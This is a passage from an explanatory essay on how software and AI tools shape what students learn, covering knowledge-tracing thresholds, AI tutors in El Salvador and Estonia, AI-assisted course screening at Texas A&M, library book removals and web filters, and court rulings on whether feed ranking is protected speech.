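new estimate = P after the answer + (1 − P after the answer) × learning rate

For the first question, the estimate is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66. The second step adds 0.34 × 0.15 for the chance that she has just learned the skill, which brings the estimate to 0.71. The table also gives results for a guess value of 0.30, which might suit questions with fewer options.

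| Correct answers in a row | Estimate with guess at 0.20 | Estimate with guess at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

When the guess parameter is 0.20, the software moves the student on after two correct answers if the threshold is 0.90, and after three if it is 0.95. Raising the guess parameter to 0.30 has the same effect as raising the threshold, because the student then needs three correct answers to reach 0.90.

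A mistake can make the difference larger than one question. Suppose the student gets the third question wrong. The software's estimate for her drops from 0.93 to 0.68, and she needs two more correct answers to get past 0.95, for a total of five questions. With the lower threshold, she would have stopped after two and never seen the question she got wrong.

A higher threshold lets through fewer students who don't know the skill but holds back more who do, so somebody has to decide which mistake is worse. If we ignore any learning along the way, a student who doesn't know the skill has a 4 per cent chance of guessing two answers correctly in a row and a 0.8 per cent chance of guessing three. A student who has mastered it has a 19 per cent chance of making at least one slip in two questions and a 27 per cent chance in three.

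### Who sets the values

| Setting | What it affects | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill map | Which skills count and in what order | The supplier's subject specialists, often working from official standards |
| Question bank | What a student has to do to show mastery | Question writers, sometimes teachers |
| Starting mastery, guess, slip and learning rate | How fast the estimate rises or falls | The supplier's data staff, who fit the numbers to past students' answers |
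| Threshold | How much proof a student needs before moving on | The supplier, though some products let schools change it |
| Deadlines and compulsory units | What a student must finish, and by when | The school or the teacher |

The fitted numbers, which seem the most objective, depend on which students supplied the data. If those students had good teachers and quiet homes, the estimated learning rate may be too high for a class without either, and the program would then move that class on too early.

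Such software usually controls pace and order more than subject matter. Raising a threshold does not change a history course's account of a civil war. But pace can still decide what a student gets to learn. A girl who is still answering fraction questions in May may not reach algebra before the summer, and her parents may never find out that a threshold of 0.95 rather than 0.90 contributed to the delay.

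### The protests against Summit Learning

The best-known protest against teaching software in American schools was against Summit Learning, and it was about the pace of learning and the use of screens. Summit Public Schools, a group of charter schools in California, built the online platform with help from Facebook engineers. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic company of Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, later supported it, and schools could use it for free. Students worked through online materials at their own speed and took a test when they felt ready. The platform relied less on prediction than knowledge tracing does, but it took many of the same decisions away from teachers.

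*The New York Times* reported that about 380 schools with 74,000 students were using Summit by spring 2019. Students in Brooklyn had walked out over it in November 2018. In two Kansas towns, parents complained that their children spent too long at laptops, came home with headaches and saw too little of their teachers. Some also objected to outside websites linked from the lessons. In McPherson, one of the two towns, 77 per cent of the middle-school parents who answered a district survey didn't want their child in a Summit classroom. Unhappy parents were probably more likely to answer, and the high school principal in the other town said that most parents at his school were satisfied.

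School boards in Connecticut and Pennsylvania dropped Summit's platform after protests. That was possible because the boards were elected and met in public, and parents could see the laptops. A parent who disliked a slip rate would have had far more trouble finding someone to complain to. It was also hard to tell who was right about Summit's effect on learning, partly because Summit had turned down a proposal from Harvard researchers to study it, as the education news site Chalkbeat reported in 2019.

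### When the software writes the lesson

An AI tutor, meaning an AI assistant for teaching, can still use a skill map and an estimate of mastery to pick the next topic, but it also writes the explanation, the example and often the question. It writes a new paragraph on the causes of a war for each student who asks, whereas a conventional program shows every student in that unit the same paragraph, which a parent or an inspector can also read.

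What the software teaches depends partly on how it was trained. In *Who Controls the Curriculum for AI?*, Michael Madaio (2026), a researcher at Google, suggests thinking of the training data as the model's own curriculum. Developers trained older tutoring systems on data collected for the purpose, but they train large language models on huge amounts of internet text and mostly keep the details secret. Madaio expects this to make lessons more alike from place to place, even though school districts differ in their standards and their students' needs.

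The system prompt can also instruct the tutor to follow the official syllabus, hold back the answer until the student has tried, or avoid a topic. *Beyond the digital enclosure*, a conceptual paper from 2026, warns that students who keep running into refusals will learn to ask only questions the model will answer, though this is a prediction rather than a finding. Some refusals protect children, but the supplier decides where the limits are, and teachers usually can't read the instructions. The supplier can also change the instructions in the middle of a term. xAI changed Grok's public prompt in 2025.

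### Grok in El Salvador

On 11 December 2025, xAI (2025) and the government of El Salvador announced that they would bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million students within two years. They promised "adaptive, curriculum-aligned tutoring" that adjusts to each student's pace and level. They plan to develop the system together and to produce "new methodologies, datasets, and frameworks" for classrooms elsewhere. President Nayib Bukele called his country a "testbed for innovation".

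The announcement included no price, no right to audit and no rules on who may use what the children type, and the contract doesn't seem to be public. *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026) quotes a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as saying that El Salvador got Grok for free. If so, the datasets may be part of what xAI gets in return. Privacy is a fair worry because Salvadorans reported in 2021 that a government-backed bitcoin app had used their personal data without permission, according to *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (Global Voices, 2026).

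It is hard to say how much of the teaching Grok does. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) reports that the government's AI programme began with ten schools in 2024, well before the agreement, and had reached 1,000 by October 2026. The magazine puts the goal at about 500,000 students, half of xAI's figure. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) names two suppliers besides Grok, Kira Learning and a company called I Hate Flying Bugs. It is unclear which of the three products picks a student's next exercise. In September Bukele gave the programme another 18 months to reach every public school, until March 2028, about three months past xAI's original two years.

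Bukele also announced that students at 171 pilot schools had scored close to the German and Swedish averages in reading, mathematics and science. The 1,198 students tested, about seven per school, took PISA for Schools, a version of the OECD's international test designed for individual schools. According to *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* (Carranza, 2026), Bukele later clarified that the government had picked schools with adequate buildings, internet connections and communities willing to take part. The pilot also included teacher training and other support, so he said that nobody should credit the AI tutors alone for the results.

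The pilot had run for just over a year when Bukele announced the scores, according to *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (Minero, 2026), so it started months before the xAI agreement. The students may well have learned a lot, but this timing also makes their scores poor evidence about Grok.

What the tutor tells students can affect freedom of expression. El Salvador's education ministry is replacing what it calls "outdated curricula" and distributing six million new textbooks, according to El Salvador INFO's *El Salvador’s Education Ministry Confirms AI Integration as Core to 2026 Public School Reform Model*. The same reform bans "inclusive language", NDTV reported. A tutor that follows this curriculum presumably has to follow the ban.

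Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks the tutor about the state of exception, the emergency regime that El Salvador has kept in force since 2022 and that human rights groups criticise. Either the ministry or xAI could change the answer for all later students with a line in the system prompt. There is no evidence that either has done this, but because each answer appears on one student's screen, evidence would be hard to find unless students or teachers kept copies.

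Competition between suppliers may not be much of a check either. In September 2026 the legislature approved rules that let the state award contracts for "national projects" in AI directly. According to *Proyectos de IA tendrán contratación directa en El Salvador* (Alegria, 2026), the national AI agency will decide which projects qualify and may include some already under way. It isn't clear whether the school programme will qualify.

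The World Bank has more leverage than most outsiders. In March 2026 it approved a $501 million loan for Salvadoran schools and tied the payments to progress in learning, effective use of technology and stronger institutions (World Bank, 2026). It could also ask for an independent audit of the tutor. Under the current terms, the government earns part of the money by getting technology used, which gives it another reason to keep the tutor running.

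### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia also brought an American company's chatbot into its schools, but it asked for changes first. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI on the school version of ChatGPT so that it answers students' queries with questions instead of solutions, according to the National Education Policy Center. Teachers in the programme, AI Leap, were also trained on Google's Gemini, and the programme's lessons cover the biases and risks of such tools. Ivo Visak, who heads the foundation that helps run the programme, says these tools "can do a lot of harm".

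The programme is much smaller than El Salvador's. OpenAI (2026) reported in May that the programme had reached over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers. OpenAI, AI Leap, the University of Tartu and Stanford University are studying how it affects learning, and OpenAI has promised to publish the findings. It is odd for a supplier to help evaluate its own product, though the involvement of two universities makes a one-sided report less likely.

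People at a public university in Estonia helped decide that ChatGPT should teach by replying with questions. OpenAI still controls the underlying model and decides what to train it on and when to replace it, so Estonia has much less influence over the assistant's knowledge than over how it teaches.

### Who should control the curriculum

Many researchers and officials want students, families and teachers to help design educational AI, an approach known as participatory design. Madaio finds this promising but doubts that it will give people much control. The approach comes from the labour movement, where workers helped design particular tools for particular workplaces. A single language model serves thousands of schools, and no one school has much influence over its training. Companies can combine the preferences of many users, but then nobody has to meet anyone who disagrees. Users also get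 a say only in the model's answers, though they might object to its training data or purpose.

His other objection comes from the history of American schools. Madaio cites the historian Campbell Scribner, who says that demands for local control of the curriculum have often been a cover for racial and class bias. Recent book bans have disproportionately affected books by or about women, people of colour and LGBTQ people. If a company invites "the community" to shape its tutor, the groups that won those disputes may well get their way again.

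Madaio doesn't think school boards solve the problem, since people with free time and influence tend to dominate their meetings too. He wants more democratic control over the training data and the output, through procedures that leave room for open conflict. The main gap in his argument is that he doesn't specify which institution should run these procedures.

One could argue that lessons should be left to experts. James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher reviewed 50 evaluations of conventional tutoring software in 2016 and found that the typical program raised test scores by 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 75th percentile. The gains were much smaller on standardised tests than on tests written to fit the program, but the specialists still seem to have built something that works. A public vote on the slip rate, the chance that a student who knows a skill still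 answers wrongly, would not improve a fractions course. Commercial suppliers can also spread the cost of writing good questions over many schools, and with a million students they can spot a badly worded question within days.

These arguments are good reasons to leave the four numbers to specialists, but they are weaker for the skill map and weakest for the explanations an AI tutor writes about history or religion. A test can show whether students learned to add fractions, but not which account of a civil war they ought to read. The market won't settle that either, because a ministry or school district buys the software and the student has to use it. The supplier loses a sale over a one-sided explanation only if an official objects to it.

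El Salvador is also a hard case for public control. Bukele won his elections easily, and his government is using its control of the curriculum to ban a way of speaking that a minority cares about. Public bodies should probably still decide what schools teach, since somebody must and voters can at least remove them. But students also need protection from the majority, including a right to ask questions and read sources that the official course leaves out.

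### Contracts, overrides and the AI Act

Schools have the most influence before they sign a contract. According to *Beyond the digital enclosure*, some procurement clauses waive the right to audit, and once a school has moved its logins, assignments and records to a platform, leaving becomes expensive. The data it can take with it often lack the context needed to make them useful elsewhere. The paper calls for audit rights, visible changes, usable access to data and a way to appeal. It also notes that a school can avoid part of the problem by running an open model on its own machines, though few schools have the staff to do this.

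For a program that uses knowledge tracing, a useful contract could require the supplier to hand over the skill map, the thresholds and a log of the program's estimates for each student. An auditor could then use paper tests to check whether students whom the software passed can do the work, and whether the software holds back some groups longer than others with the same results. An AI tutor takes more effort to check. The auditor would need the system prompt and its past versions, and would have to ask the same questions many times and in different weeks, because the answers vary. The school could also insist on notice of any change that affects lessons, and on keeping the old version until the end of term.

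Teachers need to be able to override the software by marking a skill as mastered, assigning a different unit or correcting the tutor. In a class of thirty students all doing different things, a teacher will do this only if the screen shows why the software chose a task. A record of overrides would also be useful, because if teachers across a district keep skipping the same unit, the skill map is probably wrong.

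The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the DSA, makes some of this compulsory. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". That describes adaptive learning software almost exactly, although the supplier of a very simple program might argue that a formula with four numbers isn't AI. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep documentation and design for human oversight, and schools must assign competent people to oversee the systems.

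These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education, as The National Law Review reported that month. A ban on software that infers students' emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

The Act is also better suited to older software than to AI tutors. An assistant that only answers a student's questions, without assessing her, may fall outside the education category, even though its explanations shape what she learns more than any threshold could. Suppliers of educational systems that do fall within the category generally carry out the required assessment of the software themselves, so a school that wants an outside review will still have to require it in the contract.

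## How AI is used to screen courses, books and websites

Adaptive learning software works with material that somebody has already approved. Officials have also begun to use software earlier, when deciding which courses, books and websites to allow students. One of the best-documented cases is the Texas A&M University System, a group of twelve public universities with more than 150,000 students.

### A recorded class and a new rule

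*Professors sue Texas A&M System over limits on teaching race, gender* (Priest, 2026) traces the dispute to summer 2025, when a student at the main campus in College Station secretly recorded herself confronting Melissa McCoul, who was teaching a lesson on gender identity in a children's literature course. A Republican state legislator posted the video on 8 September. The university fired McCoul the next day, saying that her material didn't match the published course description. Two faculty panels later found the firing unjustified, but the university didn't reinstate her, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (AAUP, 2026). The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and four professors filed that complaint against the system's regents. McCoul has also sued, and the system told Fortune (2026) that it would "vigorously defend" itself.

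The system's chancellor, Glenn Hegar, ordered an audit of courses at all twelve universities in response to the video. On 13 November the regents, whom the governor appoints, changed two policies. One now forbids teachers to depart from the approved syllabus. The other forbids courses to advocate "race or gender ideology" or topics related to sexual orientation or gender identity. In December the regents tightened the second policy without reading the new text aloud, The Texas Tribune reported. Core courses, which count towards the general education required of every undergraduate, may no longer teach these subjects at all. Other courses may teach them only if the university's president agrees in writing that this serves a "necessary educational purpose".

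The regents defined gender ideology as the idea that self-assessed gender identity should replace biological sex or that biological sex has less value or legitimacy. Their definition of race ideology includes content that "promotes activism". They did not define "advocate", but guidance from the system described it as requiring students to hold certain beliefs or ridiculing those beliefs. College Station's version also counted arguing for any cause as advocating, but the university withdrew that version before the spring term and did not promptly replace it.

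### What the AI tool did

James Hallmark, the vice chancellor in charge of the audit, told the regents that each university would feed its syllabi and course details into a database for AI to examine (The Texas Tribune (2025)). The university system used OpenAI's services through an existing subscription. Internal emails that The Texas Tribune obtained show that in an early test, Korry Castillo, the system's chief strategy officer, asked the tool how many courses at one of the universities discussed feminism. She got a different number each time she changed the wording slightly. She wondered whether the tool was learning from her earlier queries or whether staff needed to refine their requests.

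Part of the variation may come from ambiguity in the question. A course might "discuss feminism" if the word is in its description, if it spends a week on votes for women, or if students read Virginia Woolf. A language model may interpret the question differently when the wording changes. A keyword search would at least return the same list each time, but T. Philip Nichols of Baylor University told the newspaper that finding a topic in a syllabus does not show how a teacher handles it.

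A colleague warned Castillo that training could reduce the tool's inaccuracy but probably not eliminate it. Even a fairly accurate tool would produce mostly false alarms if few courses broke the rule. If 100 of 5,400 syllabi broke it, and the tool found 90 of them but also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other 5,300, it would flag 355 courses. Of these, 265, or about three in four, would comply with the rule.

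A spokesman said that "people, not software" would make all decisions. Castillo expected about 20 employees to run hundreds of queries each semester. She wrote that she would share search terms in person or by phone instead of by email, and the system didn't give the newspaper a list of the terms. This would make it hard for professors to find out why their courses came up in a search.

### What people decided

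In January 2026 Hallmark said that AI had been used to screen courses under the new policy, according to the radio station WTAW's *Update From The Texas A&M System And The A&M President* (2026). But the much-quoted results from College Station came from a manual review, according to the provost's messages to staff (Texas A&M University, 2026). Professors and department heads checked about 5,400 syllabi and changed hundreds of them. Deans sent 54 courses to the provost and the president, who granted 48 exceptions, mostly for clinical training in psychology and medicine. The university cancelled six courses, or 0.11 per cent, including Religions of the World and Introduction to Race and Ethnicity.

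The system hasn't published what its AI tool flagged, and there is no public evidence that the tool led to any of the six cancellations. It could still have influenced them, for instance if system staff passed on the names of courses.

The low cancellation figure also leaves out most of what the policy changed. The university began closing its women's and gender studies programme, which had 25 students majoring and 31 minoring (Texas Scorecard), citing both the policy and low enrolment. Some professors cut material in advance. The AAUP describes one who dropped a foundational book because he feared losing the whole course, although he didn't think he was advocating anything.

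Leonard Bright's dean cancelled his graduate course on ethics in public policy after it had met once. Bright, who heads the AAUP's College Station chapter, says in the complaint that the dean wanted the syllabus to list every time sexual orientation would come up. Bright replied that he couldn't know this in a discussion class. He also feared punishment for departing from the syllabus if a student raised the subject on another day. PEN America reports that the dean wrote in his announcement that Bright had "declined" to give the information.

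### The Plato reading

In January the university told Martin Peterson, a philosophy professor, to either teach a different course or remove his units on race and gender, and the accompanying Plato readings, from a core course on moral problems. One reading was the passage of the *Symposium* in which Aristophanes explains love with a myth about double-bodied humans of three sexes, whom Zeus cut in half. Peterson replaced the material with lectures on free speech and academic freedom. He has since moved to Southern Methodist University.

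Texas A&M's interim president, Tommy Williams, wrote that it was "simply not true" that the university was banning Plato altogether. A university press release added that at least a dozen classes would still teach his works (Texas A&M University (2026)). Daily Nous' *A Dishonest Response from TAMU President Tommy Williams* (2026) objects that the news reports had not claimed this. They had said, correctly, that one professor had to take Plato out of one course.

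A second dispute is about Peterson's motives. An academic quoted in The College Fix calls the episode a "set-up" because the Plato excerpts weren't in the autumn 2024 version of the course. FIRE (2026), a free-speech organisation, wrote to the university that the disputed material had long been part of the course. Both could be right if Peterson had taught the themes for years and added Plato later. Even if he meant to test the rule, administrators decided that it covered Plato, and nothing suggests that software picked out the reading.

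### Word lists and rewritten courses

The clearest claim that software screened individual syllabi concerns Tarleton State University, another member of the system. The AAUP says history professors there had to upload their syllabi to an "AI-powered platform" called Simple Syllabus in December 2025. Their department head warned that words such as "diverse", "bias", "gender" and "climate" would get "extra scrutiny". Aaron George, one of the plaintiffs, later had to drop *The Gay Manifesto* and a book on white flight from one course, but the course kept an essay against equal rights for women by the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly.

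In another of George's courses, the university objected to a sentence saying that the Fourteenth Amendment had protected groups including African Americans, LGBTQ+ Americans and women. It did so after a complaint, not a software alert. The complaint doesn't show what the platform flagged, and these allegations come from one side. College Station has required professors to use Simple Syllabus since the autumn term, but the provost describes it as a place where department heads read and approve syllabi.

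Texas State University used AI to change the wording of courses. Administrators flagged 280 courses and gave professors a prompt to make an AI writing assistant find language that signalled advocacy and write three versions without it. They also suggested changing course titles like "Combating Racism in Healthcare" to something like "Race and Public Health in America". Students learn less about the course from the vaguer title, although universities had defended course audits as a way to tell students what they were signing up for.

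### The core curriculum and the lawsuits

On 3 September 2026 the A&M regents removed 350 entries from the universities' lists of core courses, kept 1,254 and added 26, according to Duke Law's *Texas A&M System*. College Station lost 103, including Women Writers, Climate Change and Bible as Literature. The system says universities may still offer these courses, but students have limited room for courses that don't count towards a requirement, and the AAUP says enrolment often fell steeply when a course lost its core status. Like a post demoted on a social network, a course removed from the list may remain available but reach fewer people.

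This review was formally separate from the policy on race and gender. A state law, Senate Bill 37, requires regents to check that core courses are "foundational and fundamental", and a specialised course could fail that test for ordinary academic reasons. Bright called the choices "a political decision" (Priest, 2026, *About 200 courses may be cut from Texas A&M System's core offerings*). The number of affected courses on women, race and sexuality supports his view, although the loss of Bible as Literature doesn't fit the pattern.

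The AAUP sued on 3 August, arguing that the policy discriminates against particular viewpoints and is too vague to follow. The system says the lawsuit has no merit. The case was still pending in September. The association had already sued the Texas Tech University System over similar rules and asked the court to suspend them (AAUP).

### Asking ChatGPT about library books

A 2023 Iowa law required schools to remove library books that described or depicted a sex act. Bridgette Exman, an assistant superintendent in Mason City, said it was "simply not feasible" to read every book. Her district listed books often challenged elsewhere and asked ChatGPT whether each one contained a description of a sex act. The district removed 19 books from its libraries, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*.

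*Popular Science* then asked ChatGPT whether the same 19 books contained explicit or sexual scenes, and it flagged only four. The magazine had worded its question differently, so the answers aren't strictly comparable, but whether a school keeps a book shouldn't depend on how the question is phrased. ChatGPT answered from its training without consulting the books themselves, and its training data probably included a good deal of argument about whether schools should carry them.

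The question in Mason City, whether a novel describes a sex act, was narrower than the one in Texas. A librarian could have answered it by reading the books, since there were only 19. In Texas, someone would have to define "advocates" before a reader could judge whether a syllabus advocates an ideology.

### School web filters

Web filters have been in use longer than any of these reviews and have screened far more material. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 requires schools that receive certain federal internet subsidies to block obscene images and images harmful to minors. Filter companies sort websites into categories, and each district chooses which categories to block.

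In 2024 the news site The Markup obtained records from 16 school districts in 11 states. The districts had blocked much more than pornography, including sex education, information for LGBTQ+ students and suicide-prevention sites. In one Missouri district, a student couldn't read analyses of the *Odyssey* and another couldn't open a picture of the sprinter Florence Griffith Joyner. The message on their screens cited federal law or the district's own requirements, so they couldn't tell which had caused the block.

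Richardson, Resnick and colleagues tested web filters that schools and libraries commonly used, measuring their error rates on pornographic sites and health information sites, in a 2002 study in the medical journal *JAMA*.

| Filter setting | Pornographic sites blocked | Health sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Intermediate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

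The strictest setting blocked four more of every hundred pornographic sites than the loosest, and about 23 more of every hundred health sites. These filters are long out of date and today's may do better, but any district that tightens a filter faces the same kind of trade-off. A cautious administrator will tend to choose the strict setting, because parents complain about pornography and few students report a blocked health page.

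### From a rule to a list

All these reviews begin with a rule that people disagree about, such as a ban on advocacy or a duty to protect children from harm. Somebody has to turn the rule into a query, a word list or a category before software can apply it, and much of the judgement happens at that point, often out of public view. Once the software has produced a list, the teacher, librarian or author has to explain why a listed item should stay, sometimes without knowing why it is there, whereas previously the person who wanted it removed had to explain what was wrong with it.

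A person who checks a list of flagged courses can correct false alarms, but may not want to. An official can cite the policy when cancelling a flagged course, but takes the blame for clearing it if a recording of it later goes viral. Human review is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, unless the reviewer must give reasons and the teacher can appeal.

Supporters of the Texas reviews argue that these are public universities, so somebody has to decide what they teach, and voters can hold regents to account, if only through the governor. Hegar said the aim was to "balance academic freedom with academic responsibility" (Higher Ed Dive). *Political oversight reaches Texas college classrooms* (Phillips, 2026) quotes A&M officials as saying that academic freedom "does not create an unrestricted license to teach any topic". Both points are reasonable. A department can't teach whatever it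 likes in a course called introductory chemistry, and students should be able to trust the catalogue.

The system also wants to evaluate every undergraduate course every semester (Texas A&M System), which would be a lot of work without AI. Yet College Station reviewed 5,400 syllabi by hand in several weeks, because professors and department heads did the work. With AI, a small central office could search the courses at all twelve universities without asking the people who know the subject. FIRE had warned the regents in November 2025 that centralising approval would give outside political forces a single person to pressure.

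Critics use "academic freedom" to mean that professors decide how to teach a subject within the standards of their field, while a governing board remains free to choose which degrees to offer. The Texas policy goes much further, covering individual readings and the answers a professor gives in class. Even an AI tool that made no mistakes would resolve only the complaint about unreliable output, not the one about control.

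### Whether library shelves are government speech

When an American government speaks for itself, it may choose its message. A city can campaign against smoking without paying for advertisements promoting it. If a public library's collection counts as government speech, officials may remove a book because they dislike its ideas.

The Supreme Court considered a similar case in *Island Trees v. Pico* (1982). A school board on Long Island had removed nine books, including Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five*, after some of its members brought back lists of objectionable titles from a conservative parents' conference. Four justices concluded that boards may not remove library books "simply because they dislike the ideas contained in those books", though they may remove books that are vulgar or educationally unsuitable. These justices gave boards more freedom over classroom teaching. The principle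 did not win a majority, because a fifth justice agreed only that the case should go to trial.

Lower courts often followed *Pico* anyway, including the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The Fifth Circuit changed course in May 2025 in *Little v. Llano County*. Readers had sued a Texas county for removing 17 books from its public libraries, including works on racism and sexuality and some children's books about flatulence. The court held, by ten votes to seven, that the right to receive information doesn't entitle anyone to receive it from a public library. The European Court's *Leander* rule is similarly narrow.

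The lead opinion also called a library's choice of books government speech, comparing the library to the editor of an anthology, but that part didn't win a majority. The comparison has some force because librarians do select books, but a library that stocks both Marx and Hayek can hardly be endorsing both. In a 2024 case about Iowa's book law, the Eighth Circuit rejected the state's government-speech argument because it doubted that the public sees school library books as government speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Llano case in December 2025, so the ruling remains in force in the three states but isn't a precedent for the rest of the country.

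The Fifth Circuit also noted that disappointed readers can buy a book or borrow it from a friend. That is true of most adults, but less true of a 13-year-old whose school has removed the book and filtered the laptop. When the Supreme Court upheld the filtering law for public libraries in 2003, several justices relied on the fact that an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a site.

None of these rulings decides what professors may say in class. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their jobs, but it left open whether this applies to teaching and scholarship. FIRE relies on a 2001 decision by another appeals court that protects classroom speech relevant to the subject, but that decision predates *Garcetti* and doesn't bind courts in Texas. The AAUP's claim that the policy is too vague may be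 easier to win, because even an employer that is allowed to choose what its staff teach should have to tell them what is forbidden before punishing them.

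## Whose speech a ranking is in law

The Texas disputes set a public employer against its own teachers. When a private company ranks what people see, at least three parties can claim their freedom of expression is at stake. In the case of the teacher who posted the flood picture on X, the company can argue that the order of its feed is its own speech, just as a newspaper's front page is. The teacher wants her picture to reach people, and the man in her town has an interest in receiving it.

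If X ranks the picture high, nobody complains. But a law that gives one of the three a right usually takes something from another.

| Rule | Who gains | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms may not demote posts for their viewpoint (Texas, 2021) | People with views the platform dislikes | The company; users who wanted fewer such posts |
| Platforms need a parent's consent to personalise a minor's feed (California, 2024) | Parents; teenagers who can't stop scrolling | The company; teenagers who like their recommendations; little-known posters |
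| Injured users may sue over recommendations (a 2024 ruling on TikTok) | Injured users and their families | The company; people who post on risky subjects, if a cautious platform stops recommending them |

Having no law doesn't settle the conflict either, because a company that is free to rank as it likes can disappoint both the teacher and the man.

### The feed as an edited work

In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws against what their legislators saw as social media platforms' bias against conservatives. Texas barred the largest platforms from removing posts or making them less visible because of their viewpoint. Florida barred platforms from demoting posts by or about election candidates. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged both laws with another industry group, CCIA. The two cases reached the Supreme Court as *Moody v. NetChoice*.

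On 1 July 2024 the Court set aside both appeals courts' judgments and sent the cases back. The industry groups had attacked the laws "on their face", meaning in all or most of their applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) explains that neither appeals court had examined everything the laws covered. The Court therefore didn't decide whether either law was constitutional.

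A majority still explained how the First Amendment applies to Facebook's main feed and YouTube's home page. Justice Elena Kagan relied on older cases about people forced to carry someone else's message. In 1974 the Court had struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In 1995 it had let the organisers of a Boston parade keep out a group whose message they didn't want. By the same reasoning, a platform that removes, labels or demotes posts under its own rules is making an expressive product, even if it lets nearly everything through. Kagan wrote that a government may not change what private speakers say in order to get a better balance of views, which was Texas's aim.

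The legal scholar Kosseff reads the opinion as promising online speech the same protection as offline speech. Tom McBrien, a lawyer at the privacy advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), reads it more narrowly. His *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (2024) argues that the opinion protects platforms when they enforce their content guidelines and leaves them to prove that other kinds of curation are expressive.

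The original laws are still in court. In June 2026 the Florida judge repeated that moderation is protected, but refused to decide the case for either side without a trial, as Masnick and Gellis report on Techdirt.

The industry argues that ranking is editing. CCIA's *On Algorithms, Expression, and the First Amendment* (2026) defends the use of algorithms to edit and curate as constitutionally protected. This is convincing where a company behaves like an editor, as Apple's staff do when they pick top stories or as Meta did when it reduced political content. It is less convincing for the rest of the feed, because nobody at Facebook knows what a given user will see, whereas an editor has at least some idea of what is in the paper.

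Even if all ranking counts as speech, governments can regulate it. A law that doesn't target particular content only has to pass intermediate scrutiny, and the law that forced TikTok's sale passed it.

### Feeds that follow the user

In a footnote, Kagan's majority said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and give people what they appear to want, without regard to any content standards.

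Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, also questioned whether a feed is expressive if the algorithm automatically shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She then imagined owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a language model to decide what that means, and asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice. A newspaper owner who never reads the pages can rely on an editor who has such rights, but software has none. The question is no longer hypothetical, because X already uses an AI model to label posts that fish for replies. One answer is that whoever wrote the model's instructions made the choice, though this works better for a precise instruction than for a single word such as "hateful".

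California's Senate Bill 976 of 2024 has brought the issue in the footnote into dispute. Under the law, a feed is "addictive" if it selects or prioritises other users' posts based on information about the user or their device. Search results and posts from creators the user has asked to see are exempt. A platform that knows a user is a minor may not supply such a feed without "verifiable parental consent". Platforms must also let parents limit the time their child spends on it, with a default of one hour a day. From 1 January 2027, platforms will have to work out which users are minors.

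In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled mostly against NetChoice and placed algorithms on a spectrum. The more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the more likely it is to be expressive, while one that only gives users what they seem to want "probably is not". Each company would have to show where its own algorithm falls. The court did block a rule that hid the number of likes from minors, because the rule forbade a particular piece of information and so restricted speech.

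Meta, TikTok and Google then brought their own cases. Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that it makes "expressive choices" about what its feeds display and in what order. The trial judge disagreed on 5 August 2026. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) summarised each company's supposed message as roughly "we think you will find this content interesting". He held that the companies' software, rather than the companies themselves, selects "this content" by combining its predictions of how the user will react. Such a feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He wrote that when a feed fills with cat videos, nobody in the boardroom has decided that cats are good. A ban on hate speech is different because it expresses a moral judgement, and the California law doesn't affect such bans.

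The mirror comparison rests on a good argument. A supermarket that moves its best-selling cereal to eye level isn't saying anything about cereal, even though a manager chose the shelf. Similarly, a company that ranks content only to maximise the time people spend in its app isn't expressing much of a view. EPIC, which filed a brief in the case, calls this kind of ranking "content-agnostic" engagement maximisation.

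But what a feed shows depends on who owns it, because users' behaviour can't supply the ranking weights and someone at the company has to choose them. Davila replies that human involvement doesn't give a message to a process that has none. That is fair when the weights serve only to keep people scrolling, but it is harder to accept when a company changes them to favour conversations between friends, as Facebook did in 2018, because that change reflects a view about what is worth seeing.

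Davila also separates moderation, which determines what may appear, from personalisation, which determines who sees it. X's reply-bait label makes that distinction less clear, but X wasn't a party to the case, and Davila found that the two functions could be separated in the three companies' systems.

Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that the ruling rests on a question Barrett asked but never answered. Davila also relied on a separate opinion in *Moody* by Justice Samuel Alito, which only three justices supported.

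Nelson wrote that an algorithm promoting the platform's own message is likely to be protected speech. If so, a multiplier that boosts Elon Musk's posts a thousandfold has a stronger claim to protection than a ranking that treats every account alike. This isn't absurd, since newspapers have the same freedom to be partisan, but the distinction gives a company that wants constitutional protection a reason to favour its own views.

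### What the teenager may receive

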